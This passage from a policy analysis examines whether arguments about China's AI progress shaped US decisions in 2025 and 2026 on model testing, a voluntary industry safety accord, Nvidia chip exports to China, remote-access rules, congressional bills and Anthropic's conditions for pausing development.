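The testing order is stronger evidence that claims about China influenced policy. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed what AI could do in cyberattacks, officials drafted an order under which companies could volunteer new models for government testing 90 days before release. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony in May, hours before it was due to start. He told reporters "We're leading China" and said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". About two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed a version that cut the 90 days to 30, as Sheehan recounts.

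In this case, Trump made the claim before the text changed, and the change was consistent with it. If the lead was about eight months, as the Commerce Department had estimated, a 90-day wait would use up more than a third of it and a 30-day wait about an eighth. But a company can keep training its next model while officials test the finished one, so the wait would delay customers' access much more than research. The programme was also voluntary, so a company that feared losing ground could have declined to take part.

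Companies had their own reasons to want a shorter wait. Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director who put the June order into effect, clashed at times with industry figures and other officials over how to increase oversight without burdensome rules, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Trump may have been repeating the industry's objection in patriotic terms. Sheehan thinks the China argument blocked the first draft and expects opponents to use it against any stronger measure. The argument probably affected the length of the wait. But Trump still signed a testing order, and China had not fallen further behind in the two weeks between the two versions.

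Officials later imposed longer delays when a particular model worried them. Export controls made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and officials also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These measures slowed the two leading American companies but no Chinese competitor.

### Voluntary promises with dates

On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and board reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the standards "morally binding", but the accord appears to have no legal force. Trump ruled out federal regulation, though some industry leaders had asked for it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

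The companies seem to have made the commitments in response to the July break-ins much more than to anything China did. They promised to work to stop their tools from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways". Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* also gives local opposition to data centres and the executives' calls for a slower pace as background. The companies had another motive to accept voluntary rules. Their leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, and a record of policing themselves could help them argue against a stricter law.

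The China argument may have helped make the accord voluntary. Companies can abandon a voluntary promise quickly if a competitor gets close, whereas Congress might take months to change a law. But Trump's general dislike of regulation would have produced a voluntary accord anyway.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI. The group, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend the federal government's role in regulation, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to examine cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of AI models. Clayton has suggested finance as an example, because regulators there developed risk models with the industry.

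His deputy, Scott Kupor, used the China argument in an interview on 12 October, when he said there was "no magical kill switch" and that adversaries would carry on if America slowed down. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* summarises the interview, in which he also said the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work. He discussed outside audits, official compliance checks and enforcement. Kupor therefore treats China's progress as a reason to avoid a general slowdown, but not as a reason to avoid checks on companies.

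The administration met the signatories again on 3 December and gave the accord a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models;
- announce how it will monitor their alignment and stop them from entering systems in unexpected ways.

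By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. This applies only to American companies, so it is another one-sided burden that Trump accepts, like the threat of prosecution.

### Selling chips to stay ahead

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. This was the latest of several reversals. In April his administration had said it would ban sales of a weaker chip, the H20, but in July it allowed them in return for 15% of the revenue, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. The Action Plan, which called for tighter enforcement of chip controls, also appeared in July.

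The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put the H200 decision into effect in January. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse each licence application, but it would now judge each one separately. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) justified the change by "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority".

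Supporters of selling better chips to China argue that the sales would help the United States stay ahead. Nvidia would earn money in a huge market, Chinese developers would keep building on American hardware, and Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would lose revenue they need to improve. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule requires exporters to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones. It also limits shipments of a chip, such as the H200, to China to half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

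Critics answer that computing power is the United States' one real advantage, because China already has the researchers, data and electricity. The number of approvals supports their concern. By 11 May 2026, officials had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips requested for companies with Chinese ties, according to a House committee report described in the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

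An H200 calculates about as fast as the older H100, though it has more memory. On the assumptions used in the previous section, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 145,000 such chips for 100 days. Tencent's allocation would therefore have been enough for one such run, and all the approved chips together would have been enough for six at once. Few of the approved chips arrived. Nvidia says its shipments were limited, and it had stopped them by November. But officials did not know this would happen when they approved the chips.

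China's behaviour also weakens the argument for selling it chips. When Trump allowed H20 sales, China's internet regulator told companies not to buy the chips, citing security. If Beijing is determined to build its own chip industry, American sales will not keep it dependent for long, although the chips would help Chinese AI developers in the meantime.

Other motives explain the decision more easily. Jensen Huang of Nvidia personally lobbied Trump to loosen the controls, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The American Conservative's opinion piece *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* notes that the administration dropped its restrictions on the H20 shortly after Huang attended a dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago, though that sequence does not prove anything by itself. Washington and Beijing had also agreed to a trade truce weeks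 before the H200 decision, and Trump was pleased to report that Xi had "responded positively".

### The chips China could rent

Chinese companies could also get American computing power by renting it abroad. Since October 2023 the United States had restricted shipments of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for" a company based in China, but the rule did not clearly cover renting them out. A Chinese developer could rent the newest Nvidia chips in a data centre in Malaysia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In May 2025 the administration dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip licences, and did not replace it for eighteen months.

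The Commerce Department finally released a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. Anyone who knows that chips are going to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if the centre gives companies based in China computing power totalling more than 12 million points on the department's scale of chip performance. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. A data centre that already provides that much has 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the recipient is based in the United States.

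The rule is consistent with fear of Chinese progress, but officials had long known about the problem. The House had passed a bill on remote access in January. Bessent had pressed for action for months, but Trump's courtship of Xi and advisers wary of commercial conflict with Beijing slowed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

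Then a scandal pushed the US government to act. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November after reports of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American intelligence officials reportedly suspected her of working for China, a claim NPR has not verified. The government is investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and the company says its business is lawful. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, the new rule was meant to calm the public outcry without provoking Beijing too much.

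The Commerce Department had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and GZERO Media reports that Trump learned of Huang's involvement with the woman in the autumn of 2025. If so, the government acted once the public learned what officials had known for a year. This is strong evidence that the scandal determined the timing, although Bessent's concern about China explains why a rule was ready.

The administration remained divided to the end. The bureau announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that phrase as a sign of the split. On the day of the rule's release, Trump described two views, one that "you don't want to insult China" and the other that the government should do what it has to do. "You can't say either is wrong or right,"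 he said. Officials had a reason to restrict chip sales because China was a rival, and a reason to wait because they were in trade talks with it.

The two chip rules are consistent if the administration wants to sell China older chips and keep it from getting the newest. Bessent said after the November rule that sales of older chips needed no further limits. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump told Fox News that Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the best. But this policy had a large gap for eighteen months.

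The new rule may also be vulnerable in court. The bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export under its regulations, and it had supported the House bill to get authority over it, but the bill has not become law. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Beijing promised "necessary measures" in response to the rule and that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion.

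### What changed in November

No known Chinese action explains why Trump became more open to guardrails in November. Xi was asking for much the same things as in July. In late October, Beijing had announced controls on AI exports, which might count as new restraint, but Trump said on 6 November that China had no guardrails, so he was not responding to the controls. The accusations about Megaspeed, if anything, gave him a reason to trust China less.

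Much more had changed in the United States. The Republicans had lost the midterms, and KJZZ reported that voters in both parties opposed unlimited growth of data centres. That month's outages included a nationwide halt to air travel and a disruption of the National Security Agency's network, according to Reuters' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism*. The Wall Street Journal attributed a string of them to software patches that engineers had installed to fix flaws found by AI. The head of US intelligence called the outages separate technical and maintenance problems, not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. The two accounts are compatible, because installing a patch is maintenance.

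The election explains the interview of 6 November better than the outages do, since the outages came after it, in the week before the intelligence chief discussed them on 18 November. By the time Trump announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November, he had fired Cairncross, and Democrats were accusing the White House of being too deferential to technology companies. James Chen of Tamkang University told CNA that Trump "desperately needed a win" in Shenzhen. All these pressures came within three weeks, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

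The change was also largely in tone. The deadlines of 3 December carry out an accord that Trump had accepted before the election, and the joint guardrails still have no published content. He did not soften his position on data centres. He urged communities to accept them, threatened to penalise companies that build them abroad, and argued that if America did not have them, "there's somebody else outside".

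### How Congress uses the argument

On chips, members of Congress mostly use the China argument against the president's policy, saying that a country in a race should not equip its competitor. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority, as Li (2026) reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. Its sponsor, New York Republican Michael Lawler, said the existing rules let China "access our tech through the cloud". Senators have proposed bills to let Congress review sales of advanced chips, make the Commerce Department track chips after export, and compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

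Another proposal, the GAIN AI Act of 2025, would have let American buyers purchase scarce chips before any went to China. Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. A House committee that still had a Republican majority published the H200 approvals on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. GZERO Media expects lawmakers to add more chip controls to this year's defence bill, which will probably come to a vote in December.

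Members of Congress disagree more about domestic rules. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and a leading supporter of the freeze on state AI laws, argues that America will beat China by innovating faster and that European-style regulation would slow it down. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also wants America to beat China but doesn't think that rules out regulation. In January 2025 he proposed cutting American AI off from China almost completely. That September, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require government evaluation of advanced AI systems before companies deploy them. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the freeze also shows that warnings about China were not enough to keep even the president's party behind it. Some senators who voted to remove it may have cared more about children's safety or states' rights than about frontier AI.

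### Anthropic's condition for a pause

Anthropic has also made its restraint depend on its rivals. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when its models need stronger safeguards. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's policy is a clearer case of influence than most of Trump's decisions, because the company wrote the condition into it. But an American competitor such as OpenAI could be enough to prevent a pause, so the policy is mainly evidence of how companies within one country put pressure on each other. Commercial pressure could also explain the policy, since a company that stops while others continue loses customers and investors.

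Anthropic's position is that a lead makes a pause feasible, which is consistent with the models of races discussed earlier. In May, Trump treated any delay as a threat to the lead, and on that view a country can never be far enough ahead to slow down. The February policy also helps explain Amodei's September essay, in which he asked governments to coordinate a slowdown that Anthropic had said it would not undertake alone without a lead.

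### Does talk of a race change minds?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of racing and of somebody winning. They argue that even if no race is under way, the talk can make governments fear one another, discourage open discussion of how to manage the technology, and encourage developers to neglect safety. They recommend that people describe AI as a shared project wherever they honestly can. They did not measure the effects of talking about a race.

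In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there was little evidence that China was in an all-out race to superintelligence, but that Americans used the idea anyway to justify speed and resist regulation. He fears the race could become real if China responds to American efforts. The use of this argument is weak evidence that it changed policy, because a lobbyist who cites China in every meeting may be persuading officials, or may be giving officials who already agree with him a respectable justification.

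Polls suggest that the argument has not convinced the American public. In the spring of 2025 Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation that promotes American technological leadership, to survey more than 3,000 adults. Four in five wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Similarly, most adults in the AP-NORC survey of September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly.

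Neither result shows that race talk has no effect, because respondents might have been even more cautious without it. To measure the effect, a pollster would have to ask two randomly chosen groups the same question about regulation and mention China's progress to only one. The laboratory experiment described earlier, in which fear of falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development, comes closer to testing cause and effect. But its participants were competing themselves, which is a different position from that of a senator hearing about China from a lobbyist.
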